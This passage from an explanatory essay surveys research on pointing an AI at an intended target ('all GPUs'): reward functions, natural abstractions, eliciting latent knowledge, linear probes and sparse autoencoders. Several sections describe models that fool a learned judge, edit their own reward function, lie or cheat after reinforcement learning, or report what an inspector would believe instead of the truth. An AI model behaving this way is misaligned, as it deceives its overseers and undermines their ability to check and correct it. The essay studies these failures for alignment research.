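He also has the other side answer, in an imagined conversation, that the reward does not have to be simple code. Developers already train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, trained on people's judgements of good and bad answers, gives the score. A defender could go further and have a language model read the plain-English instruction, examine what the AI did and score it. The reward would then contain the ordinary concept of a GPU.

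Byrnes replies that RLHF works because it changes the model only a little. It favours some of the behaviours pretraining produced over others, and developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. If they train harder against the judge, the model finds answers that score well only because they fool the judge. His opponent objects that this is harmless, since the model just starts printing "bean bean bean". Byrnes thinks it is harmless only because current reinforcement learning is a poor way to acquire complex skills. An AI that could acquire them this way would fool the judge competently. Its scores would also be equally consistent with two goals, "act only on GPUs" and "never let the judge see you act on anything else".

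He does not think every wrongly learned goal is dangerous. An AI that keeps learning as it works gets a low score after a mistake and adjusts. One exception is an irreversible action, such as editing its own reward function, where the correction comes too late. Destroying the wrong machine is also irreversible, although the AI could learn from that mistake before destroying another.

This argument is weak against plain instructions to recent language models, as Byrnes accepts. He thinks it is getting stronger, because developers now do more reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as passing software tests, and users have reported more lying and cheating from the resulting models. Defenders of plain instructions can answer that this training still starts from a model that has human concepts and mostly acts on them, so it does not have to build a goal from nothing. The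 disagreement is largely about whether that starting point will survive much heavier training, and whether future AI will have it at all. Byrnes's main prediction concerns "brain-like AGI", a kind of AI that nobody had invented when he wrote. He thinks a good reward function is possible even for that kind of AI, perhaps in a few hundred lines of code or fewer, but says nobody knows how to write it.

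### Why different minds might form the same concepts

Even a well-motivated AI will follow a plain instruction correctly only if its concepts match the speaker's. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed, gives a general reason to expect that they will. According to the hypothesis, the structure of the world favours certain concepts, so a wide range of minds that learn about the same world will arrive at roughly the same ones. Yudkowsky took nearly the opposite view in *AGI Ruin*, writing that an AI's thoughts are not built from the concepts people use.

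*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) begins with a puzzle that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous: two models of the world can make identical predictions while having completely different internal structures. Yet babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which suggests that they already divide the world into much the same things as adults do before they hear the word. Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions that guarantee such agreement.

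They imagine two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each of them explains the connection between the parts by an unobserved quantity, called a latent. If X₁ and X₂ are the molecules in two separate regions of a container of gas, Alice's latent might be the temperature. A latent, written Λ, is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ contains no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
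- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

Temperature nearly meets both conditions. Measuring it in either region gives almost the same value, and someone who knows the temperature can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one region from the exact positions and speeds of those in the other.

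Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob uses that meets the mediation condition. Anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could therefore, in principle, work out the value of Alice's. This is because X₁ and X₂ each contain the value of Alice's latent, and Bob's latent accounts for all the information they have in common, so it must contain that value too.

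On these assumptions, natural latents are also the only ones that guarantee translation. Bob could choose X₁ as his latent, because once X₁ is known, looking at it again adds nothing about X₂, or he could choose X₂. Alice's latent is a function of Bob's in both cases only if someone can work it out from either part alone, which is the redundancy condition. If Bob's latent is natural as well, each latent determines the other.

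The theorem still applies when its conditions hold only approximately, as they do in real cases. In one worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and records whether heads or tails came up more often in each. Knowing the second batch's result leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first's. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits, twice that figure.

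The guarantee depends on demanding assumptions. Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about both parts and agree on where one part ends and the other begins. An AI that predicted hardware much better than any engineer would break the first assumption, at least for the things it predicted better. Bob's latent must also account for the whole connection between the parts. There may be no natural latent at all, and Wentworth and Lorell say that the interesting ones are usually approximate. The theorem also proves that a translation exists without showing how to find it. People would still have to work out which words refer to which latents, which for an AI means looking inside it.

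### Why "H100" is sharper than "GPU"

The theorem applies well to a mass-produced chip. Let X₁ be one H100 and X₂ another, and let Λ be the H100's design. Someone can learn the design by thoroughly examining either chip, so Λ meets the redundancy condition. For someone who already knows the design, a scratch or a faulty circuit on one chip reveals almost nothing about the other, so Λ nearly meets the mediation condition too. It doesn't meet it exactly because chips from the same factory batch can share a flaw.

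Nvidia has made H100s in very large numbers, so any system that predicts data centres well would benefit from representing the design once and reusing it. This applies even to an AI that describes a server room only as materials, electric currents and heat. If its description accounts for everything that two H100s have in common, it must contain the design somewhere, though perhaps not as a separate item.

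"GPU" has much weaker support. Suppose X₁ is an H100 and X₂ is an Nvidia gaming card. Knowing that both are GPUs does not account for everything they share, because Nvidia's chips also have similar circuits and run the same software. A latent such as "Nvidia's designs of that period" accounts for more. If X₂ is instead a Google TPU, the two chips still share circuits for multiplying matrices and fast stacked memory, although only one is a GPU. Much of what these chips have in common therefore belongs to categories narrower or wider than "GPU". An AI that had learned about hardware only from measurements could predict these shared features well without distinguishing GPUs from other accelerators.

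Drawing that line also helps a language model predict what people write. A model could learn how people use the word "GPU" from either of two large collections of hardware articles, and that usage explains part of what the collections have in common. So the usage may be close to a natural latent, even if no single physical property of the chips is. If so, the model would learn people's concept of a GPU, including its unclear edges.

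Instead of "all GPUs", developers could list every accelerator design on the market and tell the AI to act on each unit of those designs. They would settle borderline cases when writing the list, and the AI would need only concepts like "H100", which are more precise than "GPU". But the list would miss secret designs and any designs released after it was written.

### Whether different models represent things alike

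Wentworth and Lorell cite one line of experiments as evidence that AI systems do converge. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations become more alike and approach a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

Researchers can test this by comparing neighbours. They give photographs to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model. For each photograph, they find the ten others that the vision model represents most similarly, do the same for its caption in the language model, and count how many of the ten match. If the vision model places a photograph of an H100 near those of other accelerators and far from those of network cards, and the language model does the same with the captions, the two models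 agree by this measure. Other measures compare the similarities between all the items at once.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can look alike by chance. They use more numbers to represent each item, which raises some similarity scores even for unrelated models. They also have more layers, which makes a lucky match more likely because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which photograph and measured how similar the models still looked.

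Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 pairs of images and texts. The correlation between a standard measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that as models improve, their representations become more alike in which things are close together, but not in how far apart things are.

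Even the agreement on neighbours depends on the test. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that this agreement collapses on larger collections of items, which suggests that models share only a coarse structure. The former paper traces at least part of the collapse to the test becoming stricter, since the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 items but the closest 0.01% of 100,000. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, the overlap stayed fairly stable. Shi and colleagues also found that correcting for chance matches between layers can by itself remove a trend, and they consider it an open question whether models converge overall.

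Fine detail matters most in a specification. Coarse agreement is enough to separate chips from coolers, but separating a GPU from a similar accelerator requires finer agreement, for which the evidence is weakest.

Representations may also be similar for reasons other than a shared reality. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside them. On a measure of overall similarity, untrained models scored 0.864 and trained models only 0.612, so part of the resemblance comes from the models' similar designs. The trained models agreed mainly in how they processed a question, and much less in how they reasoned towards an answer. Gröger and colleagues found this kind of measure easy to inflate, so the exact scores deserve some caution.

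*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similarity between representations does not settle what they represent, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. If something in an AI responds both to GPUs and to convincing empty display cards, it could represent "GPU" and sometimes be wrong, or represent "GPU or display card" and always be right. Two AIs might agree perfectly and both have the second concept. The paper suggests studying how a system uses a representation to carry out tasks. That would help here, because an AI that ignored a display card after discovering it was empty would probably have the first concept.

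### Comparing models with people

Most of these experiments compare AI systems with one another, but an instruction has to pass from a person to an AI. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared 105 language models with people who had named members of everyday categories, such as fruits and trees. Of the models' answers, 92% matched at least one person's. But in 18 of 20 categories, the models chose the most typical member much more often than people did. For a type of tree, 95% of models answered "oak", which made up 31% of people's first answers. For a fruit, "orange" made up 14% of people's first answers but only 3 of the models' 828 answers.

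This suggests that an AI asked to think of GPUs will think mostly of the famous ones, though it does not show that models think an orange is not a fruit. An AI told to act on all GPUs should therefore check whether each device it finds is a GPU, rather than search only for the ones that come to mind first.

Recognising whether a device is a GPU is a different skill from defining the word. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after giving a correct definition, they misclassified a little over a quarter of examples, compared with half for random guessing. They also failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly,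 wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not.

The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will define it wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. A correct definition is therefore good evidence that a person understands the concept, but much weaker evidence that a model does. Models also contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average when asked to judge examples they had just produced.

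Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones show a similar gap on harder material. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 400 puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule for transforming coloured grids. The models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual way, by applying the rule to one new grid. Beger and colleagues also asked them to write the rule as a program, judge new examples, invent an example, repair a faulty one and work backwards from a result. The models passed all five of these tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles.

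Some of that drop is expected, since anyone is more likely to fail at least one of five tests than a single one. It is harder to explain the models' contradictions this way. When a model had written a program that solved the puzzle's examples but got another test wrong, its wrong answer disagreed with its own program 79% of the time.

The tests in which models judged new examples are the closest to deciding whether a device is a GPU. GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected about 5% of valid examples. It wrongly accepted about 2% of invalid examples that paired a grid with another grid's result, and about 8% of those that contained a human solver's mistake. On 50 new puzzles, it accepted 47% of the human mistakes. These mistakes often come from a rule close to the right one, much as a borderline device resembles a real target. The models mostly ran with low reasoning effort, so more thinking time might improve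 the results.

The gap between knowing and applying also varies a great deal by task. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) examined how well models understand what other people know and believe. On one test, a Llama model recognised the mental state in 99.4% of cases but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions that required applying it. On another test, the gaps ranged from 8.5 percentage points to slightly below zero. On part of a third test, a Qwen model did better at applying than at recognising. Changes such as making the model reason step by step recovered some of the loss. Developers therefore cannot use a model's score on rhymes or coloured grids to predict how often it would misjudge hardware, and would have to test it on hardware examples.

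How well words convey a concept also depends on the concept. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) measured this for about 1,200 concepts that apply to pieces of text. One model labelled texts according to an instruction, and a second tried to reconstruct the instruction from the labelled texts. The researchers then checked whether the two instructions produced the same labels on new texts. The models were good at conveying concepts that depend on a small, self-contained pattern, such as a joke that ends with a surprise. Their ability to convey concepts tied to social identity, such as a comic voice, seemed to have a limit that larger models would not overcome. However, people showed moderate to high agreement on 76% of the concepts that models struggled with.

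If the same pattern holds for hardware, "chip with circuits for multiplying grids of numbers" should be easy to convey. "Machine that vital services depend on" may be harder, because whether a machine qualifies depends on who uses it and what would happen without it. For the concepts that were conveyed successfully, explicit definitions and explanations helped most. An instruction in ordinary words should therefore explain what counts and why, and give the most detail about the exceptions.

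## Finding the target inside the AI

When developers tell an AI in ordinary words to act on GPUs, the AI matches the word "GPUs" to something in its world model, and the developers cannot see what it matched. They could instead look inside the AI, find whatever corresponds to a GPU in its ontology, and attach the goal to that. This task, ontology identification, is hard even for targets much easier to define than GPUs.

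### The diamond maximizer

The standard example is an imaginary AI that tries to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. Alignment researchers picked diamond because its definition seems precise. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. This avoids the arguments about what counts that arise with GPUs, so any remaining difficulty must come from connecting the definition to the AI.

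The target is easy to find in the right world model. Suppose the AI represents a scene as a list of atoms, where each entry gives the atom's element, with 6 for carbon, and the atoms it is bonded to. A programmer could write a short function that counts the 6s bonded to exactly four other 6s, and the AI could choose the plan it predicts will lead to the highest count.

To write that function, the programmer must know how the AI represents atoms. AIXI, a theoretical design for an ideal AI, illustrates what happens when the programmer doesn't know this. AIXI considers every possible program that predicts the AI's sensor readings from its actions. It gives most weight to the shortest programs that have predicted correctly so far. AIXI-tl is a finite version that considers only programs below a set length and running time.

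Suppose AIXI-tl has a webcam. Its designers know that a program's output predicts the bits the webcam will send, but they don't know what the program's intermediate steps represent. One program might track every atom in the room. Another might continue patterns from earlier pictures without representing atoms at all. A third might simulate a whole universe, find an advanced civilisation in it and induce that civilisation to work out the next bits. To count diamonds with the third program, the designers' function would have to decode the simulated universe, locate the civilisation and find the idea of diamond in its inhabitants' thoughts. No general rule works for all three programs, so the designers have nothing to apply their definition of diamond to.

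A numerical definition of a GPU, such as "more than 2,000 TPP", has the same problem. It is as precise as "bonded to four others", but someone has to find a device in the AI's world model before they can calculate its TPP.

### A world model with objects to look up

One proposal is to restrict the AI's world model to a particular form, such as a dynamic Bayesian network, instead of allowing any program. A dynamic Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects, and it describes how the world changes from one moment to the next. Such networks can still represent any program that uses a limited amount of memory, but designers could ask for the cause of a picture of a diamond, a question that makes no sense for an arbitrary program. The proposal fails if the most natural network simulates some other program, because the diamond is then hidden again inside that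 program.

A richer language might describe the world as objects that affect one another and belong to categories. Designers would hope that the model that predicts best already contained a category for diamond, say number 803,844, and that they would know how to find it. They could search for things that match a description of diamond's atoms, each made of six each of three kinds of particle close together and linked to four similar things. They could also search for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. If several categories matched, the AI could ask its programmers which one they meant.

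With a model like this, designers could look for GPUs by searching for pieces of silicon that carry thousands of nearly identical arithmetic circuits. Because the model describes causes, they could also use it to predict whether a device could multiply two grids of numbers and how long it would take. They could then estimate the computing capacity of an unmarked chip with no data sheet. The model would also have separate entries for the device, its image, the labeller's belief and the button she presses, so designers could specify the device itself as the target.

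It would not settle borderline cases, and it would be hard to build. A practical AI cannot track every atom, so it would think about an aeroplane's wings when studying flight and about atoms when doing chemistry. Similarly, it might treat a data centre as a 50-megawatt load when planning a power grid and as rows of racks when planning an inspection. The researchers who set out the diamond problem knew of no formal theory for reasoning across such levels of detail.

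*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) separates problems of granularity, or level of detail, from problems of context. Finding a chip in a description of electric currents is a problem of granularity, while working out whether that chip is networked with other GPUs, as one version of the target requires, is a problem of context.

### Asking the AI what it knows

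Today's neural networks store information across billions of learned numbers, not in a numbered list of categories, so they are closer to AIXI's opaque programs than to the models in the proposal. Another approach is to train part of the network to answer questions about the information encoded in the rest.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains why this is difficult. Its example is the SmartVault, a building in which an AI guards a diamond. A network called the predictor takes in camera footage and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge the predicted footage, and the AI carries out a plan that looks good to them. Some plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must take such changes into account to get the footage right,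 but nobody watching the footage would know about them.

Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal workings and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on cases simple enough for people to answer and hope that it stays honest in harder ones. But two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in training. A direct translator looks up the answer in the predictor's world model and puts it into human terms. A human simulator uses only the footage and the plan to work out what a person would conclude from them.

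Suppose the question is "Is there a GPU in this building?" and the predictor represents a building by the material and electric current at each point. The direct translator checks whether any region inside the walls has the pattern of a GPU. The human simulator predicts what an inspector would say after watching the cameras.

| Building | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Office with a gaming computer on a desk | Yes | Yes |
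| Empty warehouse | No | No |
| Servers behind a false wall, with old footage playing on the cameras | Yes | No |
| Racks of empty GPU cases with heaters inside | No | Yes |

If the training set contains only buildings like the first two, both reporters get every answer right. Any mistakes the inspector makes favour the human simulator, just as the labeller's mistakes favoured the button rule. An AI that relied on the human simulator would miss the hidden servers (a false negative) and act on the heaters (a false positive).

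ARC tests ideas through a kind of game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a case where it would fail. The builder could ask a colleague to hide some GPUs and supply the true labels. A reporter that imitated an ordinary inspector would then get the buildings with hidden GPUs wrong. But a reporter that imitated an extremely careful inspector, who checks every hiding place the colleague might have thought of, would match all the labels. It would fail only when a hiding place depends on something no human understands.

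AI assistants could teach people more, so that less stays hidden from them in this way. The breaker replies that training a network may be a more efficient way to gain knowledge than any process people can follow, so the predictor could still know things its inspectors don't. If people instead adopt whichever world model predicts best, that model may have no concept of "diamond" at all, and they would face the ontology identification problem again.

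The builder can also try to make the human simulator harder to learn. The simulator has to contain a model of a whole person, while the direct translator needs only the meanings of a few concepts, so a penalty for complexity might favour the translator. But the translation may grow with the predictor's world model, while the model of a person stays the same size, so the simulator could eventually be simpler. A penalty for computing time is open to a similar objection, but Christiano and colleagues found it more promising because the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done.

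They also consider penalising reporters that wait for the final footage, since an honest reporter should need only the earlier facts. This could fail if an owner first makes the cameras replay old footage and later decides whether to bring in GPUs. Once the replay starts, a reporter can predict that the inspector will answer "no", but it can learn only later whether that answer is true. A reward for answering early could therefore favour a reporter that predicts the inspector's answer over one that reports the truth.

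Entrants in a prize contest suggested many other remedies. Some assumed that a human simulator would be easy to adapt to other tasks, such as predicting how unsure a person would be, and that this would reveal it. In its *ELK prize results*, ARC answers that training could produce a scrambled simulator that nobody can adapt. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating, even the scrambled simulator would be simpler than a translator.

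These counterexamples show only that a method can fail. GPUs are a fairly favourable case, because they leave many traces and a network trained on human writing probably has concepts close to ours. ARC also limits the problem to unambiguous questions, so a reporter would not have to decide whether the Taalas chip counts. The danger is greatest when an AI understands hardware much better than its inspectors do.

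*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling the model during training how reliable each label's supervision was, and then asking it to answer as if an ideal evaluator were checking. For GPUs, the labels could come with notes such as "glanced at a photograph", "walked through the building" and "opened every cabinet". The model would have to generalize from these to an inspector who misses nothing. ARC's objection about the hidden GPUs seems to apply too, since the model might generalize only to the most careful human inspector.

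Another difficulty is that a network can represent an idea without believing it. *Two challenges for ELK* discusses how hard it is to tell beliefs from other representations. An AI that reads a seller's claim that a building is full of GPUs has to represent the claim to understand it, even if it knows the claim is false.

### Training a probe for "GPU"

Researchers already have simple tools for finding concepts in networks. The most common is the linear probe. To make one for "GPU", they would:

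1. collect descriptions or pictures of scenes and label each one for whether a GPU is present;
2. run each through the network and record its activations, the numbers that one layer of the network computes for that input;
3. find a weight for each activation so that the weighted total is high when there is a GPU and low when there is not;
4. try the probe on new scenes.

The probe's score is w·h + b, where h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant that sets the threshold. Suppose a layer had only three activations, which averaged (2, 5, 1) for scenes with a GPU and (2, 1, 1) for scenes without one. The difference is (0, 4, 0), so the probe should use only the second activation and classify a scene as "GPU" when that activation is above 3. In a large model, h may have 8,192 numbers, and w is then a direction in 8,192-dimensional space.

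A probe with so many weights can do well by memorising words. To check for this, researchers give the words random labels and train a second probe on those labels, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains. If the second probe does nearly as well, the first probe's accuracy is poor evidence that the network has the concept.

Probes for physical things already exist. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) describes probes for what appears in a car's camera images, trained separately for each layer of the network and each distance. Ten probes trained in the same way usually had similar accuracies, which varied by about 0.02 on average. The result is therefore repeatable, but all ten could have learned the same wrong feature.

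### Probes outside their training data

Most research on how far probes generalise concerns truth. Researchers train a probe on true and false statements, then test whether it detects other kinds of falsehood. This research is relevant to GPUs because a truth probe that worked on all kinds of statements could check the statement "There is a GPU in this building".

*Split Personality Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes recovered correct answers from models whose output was wrong. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple factual statements judged exam answers better than probes trained on the exam questions themselves. But *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes often failed to carry over from one task to another, because the directions learned on different tasks had little in common.

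A small change in wording can make a probe rank false statements above true ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measured probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. From the fourth layer onwards, probes trained on plain statements were almost perfect on other plain statements. But on statements containing "not", probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, so they almost always got the ranking backwards. Probes from the middle layers did not have this problem. A GPU probe from an early layer might likewise respond to "This cabinet contains no GPU" as if there were one inside.

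Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, came close to testing the difference between a direct translator and a human simulator. They asked a language model science questions, asked again after a supposed expert had given an answer, and collected the cases where the model switched to the expert's answer. They also told a model to play a dishonest person, so that its user would expect false statements. In both sets, the truth differs from what the user believes or expects.

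Probes trained on one kind of ordinary truth, such as facts or logic, scored above 0.95 on statements of that kind and also did well on the other ordinary kinds. But they scored about 0.55 on the two special sets, barely better than guessing. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the sets together, it did well on every set. The network therefore had a general direction for truth, which the narrower training had failed to find.

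To get a reliable GPU probe in the same way, developers would need examples of buildings where people are fooled about the GPUs inside, labelled by someone who knows the truth. They could stage these examples with hidden servers and empty cases, but only using tricks they can think of. They would also need to repeat the work after further training. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on the agreeable lies of a large Llama model before its chat training and 0.62 afterwards.

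*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggle with long texts and conversations of many turns, both of which occur in ordinary use. An AI that surveys the world's hardware would accumulate a very long record, but its probe would probably have been trained on short descriptions.

Developers could train a more flexible reporter, such as an "activation oracle", a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) shows that further training can leave these oracles unable to detect particular concepts. Probe results are also easy to misread. In the same paper, probes could identify the secret concept in 20 specially trained copies of a model, but they may partly have been recognising the individual copies. A GPU probe might similarly learn which catalogue each photograph came from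 instead of whether it shows a GPU.

### Finding features without labels

A probe finds only what its trainers look for. A sparse autoencoder finds concepts without labels, by breaking activations down into a large set of features of which only a few are active at once. It is a small network that turns the activations x into a much longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from f as closely as possible. Training minimises

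‖x − x̂‖² + λ × sparsity penalty

where x̂ is the rebuilt version and the penalty rises as more features become active. Afterwards, researchers look at the inputs that activate each feature and give it a name. They might find a feature that is active for H100s, gaming cards and the word "GPU", and call it the GPU feature.

Often no single feature covers the whole concept. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of punctuation, which may split into features for commas, full stops and question marks, with none for punctuation in general. "GPU" could similarly split into features for gaming cards, data-centre chips and phone graphics. According to *Tree SAE* (2026), larger autoencoders make this splitting worse. Developers could combine these features, but they would have to know that they had found them all.

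Absorption is harder to notice, because the general feature still exists but misses some cases. In one example from *Tree SAE*, a feature for female names covers every female name except Lily, because Lily has its own feature.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) sets out a proof by Chanin and colleagues of why this happens. Suppose the network uses one direction for "GPU" and adds a second when the GPU is an H100. Of ten texts that mention a GPU, nine mention some other model and one mentions an H100. If the autoencoder's features match the network's two directions, the nine texts need one active feature each and the H100 text needs two, which makes 11. The autoencoder can instead learn one feature for "GPU except H100" and another for "H100, including everything that makes it a GPU". Each text then needs only one active feature, and the autoencoder reconstructs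 exactly the same activations. The sparsity penalty therefore favours this second version, in which the apparent "GPU" feature is inactive for H100s.

An AI whose goal was tied to that "GPU" feature would miss every H100. The risk may be greatest for well-known devices, since they are the most likely to have their own features. Across many autoencoders, average absorption rates in the survey reached about 0.35, rising with the number of features and the strength of the penalty. Those rates come from comparing features with probes, so they depend on the probes being accurate.

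*C²R* (2026) attributes both problems to a penalty that is computed on each input separately, so nothing makes the autoencoder choose the same features for similar inputs. Adding a term for consistency across inputs reduced splitting and absorption without making the rebuilt activations less accurate. For a known target such as "GPU", a probe still seems the better starting point, and an autoencoder could help show which kinds of GPU the probe's trainers forgot.

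### Testing whether the network uses it

A probe may find information that the network contains but never uses. To test for this, researchers remove the probe's direction and see what changes. If u is the direction scaled to length one, they replace the activations h with

h − (h·u)u

which leaves everything except the part of h along u. They can also add to that part, which is known as steering. If u really carries the network's concept of a GPU, removing it should stop an AI that is sorting devices from telling GPUs from network cards, and leave its handling of other devices alone.

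In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 networks to continue lists of chess moves and fitted each with a probe to determine where the pieces were. An opponent then tried to provoke illegal replies while playing only legal moves, and every network made illegal moves. An opponent that chose the move most likely to cause an error succeeded at least 97% of the time against the 12 networks trained on random games.

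Another opponent chose the moves that made the probe most wrong about the board. This should have caused many illegal replies if the networks were using the board that the probe found. But it worked less well than random moves against all 12 of those networks. Against one network trained on ten million games, its success rate was 54%, compared with 67% for random moves. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board found by the probe played no causal part in choosing moves in most of their models. Researchers who studied the board game Othello had argued that it did in theirs.

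Ying and colleagues found a similar mismatch for truth. Steering the model along a direction specific to one kind of truth made it more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general direction made it slightly worse. So the direction that is best for recognising GPUs everywhere may not be the one that affects what the AI does, and a goal attached to it could have little effect.

### Whether there is a coherent world model to search

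All these tools depend on the network containing something that represents a GPU. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a network on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems, until its predictions were almost perfect. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and looked for the formula that best fitted its answers.

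Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. In one sample of solar systems, the network's answers fitted cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not include distance. Four other samples each gave a different formula, none close to Newton's. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a collection of rules of thumb.

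Researchers further trained Othello networks to draw the board after a series of moves. The drawn boards often had mistakes, but they frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks had kept "enough of" the board to predict the next move. An AI trained only to predict buildings' electricity use might similarly keep only enough information about hardware to make those predictions. Distinguishing a GPU cluster from a room of bitcoin-mining machines with the same load wouldn't improve its predictions, so nobody could find "GPU" in its world model.

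Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that the extra training damaged what it was supposed to measure. When they repeated the experiment, the network stopped using changing quantities such as speed and distance and relied on constants such as mass. Before the extra training, a linear probe recovered the inverse-square law on unfamiliar orbits with a correlation above 0.90, compared with about 0.05 afterwards. This shows that the network contained the information, but not that it used the information to predict orbits, which is the weakness of probes that Vafa and colleagues had wanted to avoid.

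*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided space into 7,000 steps along each axis, and the network had to learn which steps were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous positions and added noise during training. Their network then learned to fit ellipses, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it learned to represent forces, as Newton did. Both versions predict orbits, but someone looking for "force" would find it only in the second.

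Training data also matter. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested two Othello networks by replacing some of their moves with other legal ones. The network trained on artificial games continued almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed at once. Developers who want an AI to have a findable concept of a GPU could therefore train it on data about varied hardware and on tasks that require distinguishing GPUs from other machines.

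*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an AI agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and that others can extract this model by studying the agent's choices. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act partly at random and cannot observe their whole environment. But the method works by giving the agent goals, so anyone using it to learn how the agent models GPUs would already need a way to state goals about GPUs that the agent interprets correctly.

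### Pointing a search at the concept

If developers could find the concept, they might not need to teach the AI a goal. Wentworth proposes this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". Developers would identify the AI's internal concept of the target and the process it uses to search for plans, then rewire that process to aim at the concept. This would remove the risk that training on labels or rewards produces a different goal, because the developers would set the goal directly.

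The proposal rests on two assumptions. The first is that the AI has concepts similar to people's, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. *The pointer resolution problem* objects that the AI might have a concept for what people care about, but a very fuzzy one. Fuzziness is less of a worry for "H100" than for "human values", and "GPU" falls somewhere in between.

The other assumption is that the AI has a general search process that works for any goal. A commenter on Wentworth's post doubted this, because search is slow. An AI that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, but then most of the work is in coming up with those ten, and changing how it chooses among them achieves little. Another commenter pointed out that the chess program Stockfish gets much of its strength from shortcuts for judging which positions lead to a win, which would be no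 use if its goal were to keep as many pawns as possible.

Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the surroundings rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a useful guide whatever the destination. He also pointed out that people take on varied tasks, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, so they must have some general way of searching for plans. The first commenter accepted that an AI could work like this but still expected real systems to depend more on skills tuned to their training.

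Both kinds of shortcut would matter for GPUs. Suppose an AI has learned to find faulty solar panels in satellite pictures. If developers then changed its target to GPUs, its knowledge of roads and buildings would still help, but its habit of looking at sunny roofs could mean it rarely looked where GPUs are, even if its concept of a GPU were perfect.

Wentworth did not think the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expected that developers would usually have to combine several concepts in the AI's internal language to write the target, instead of picking out one. "All GPUs and nothing else" certainly needs more than one, because pointing the search at "GPU" specifies what to look for but not what to protect, such as hospitals, power lines and people.

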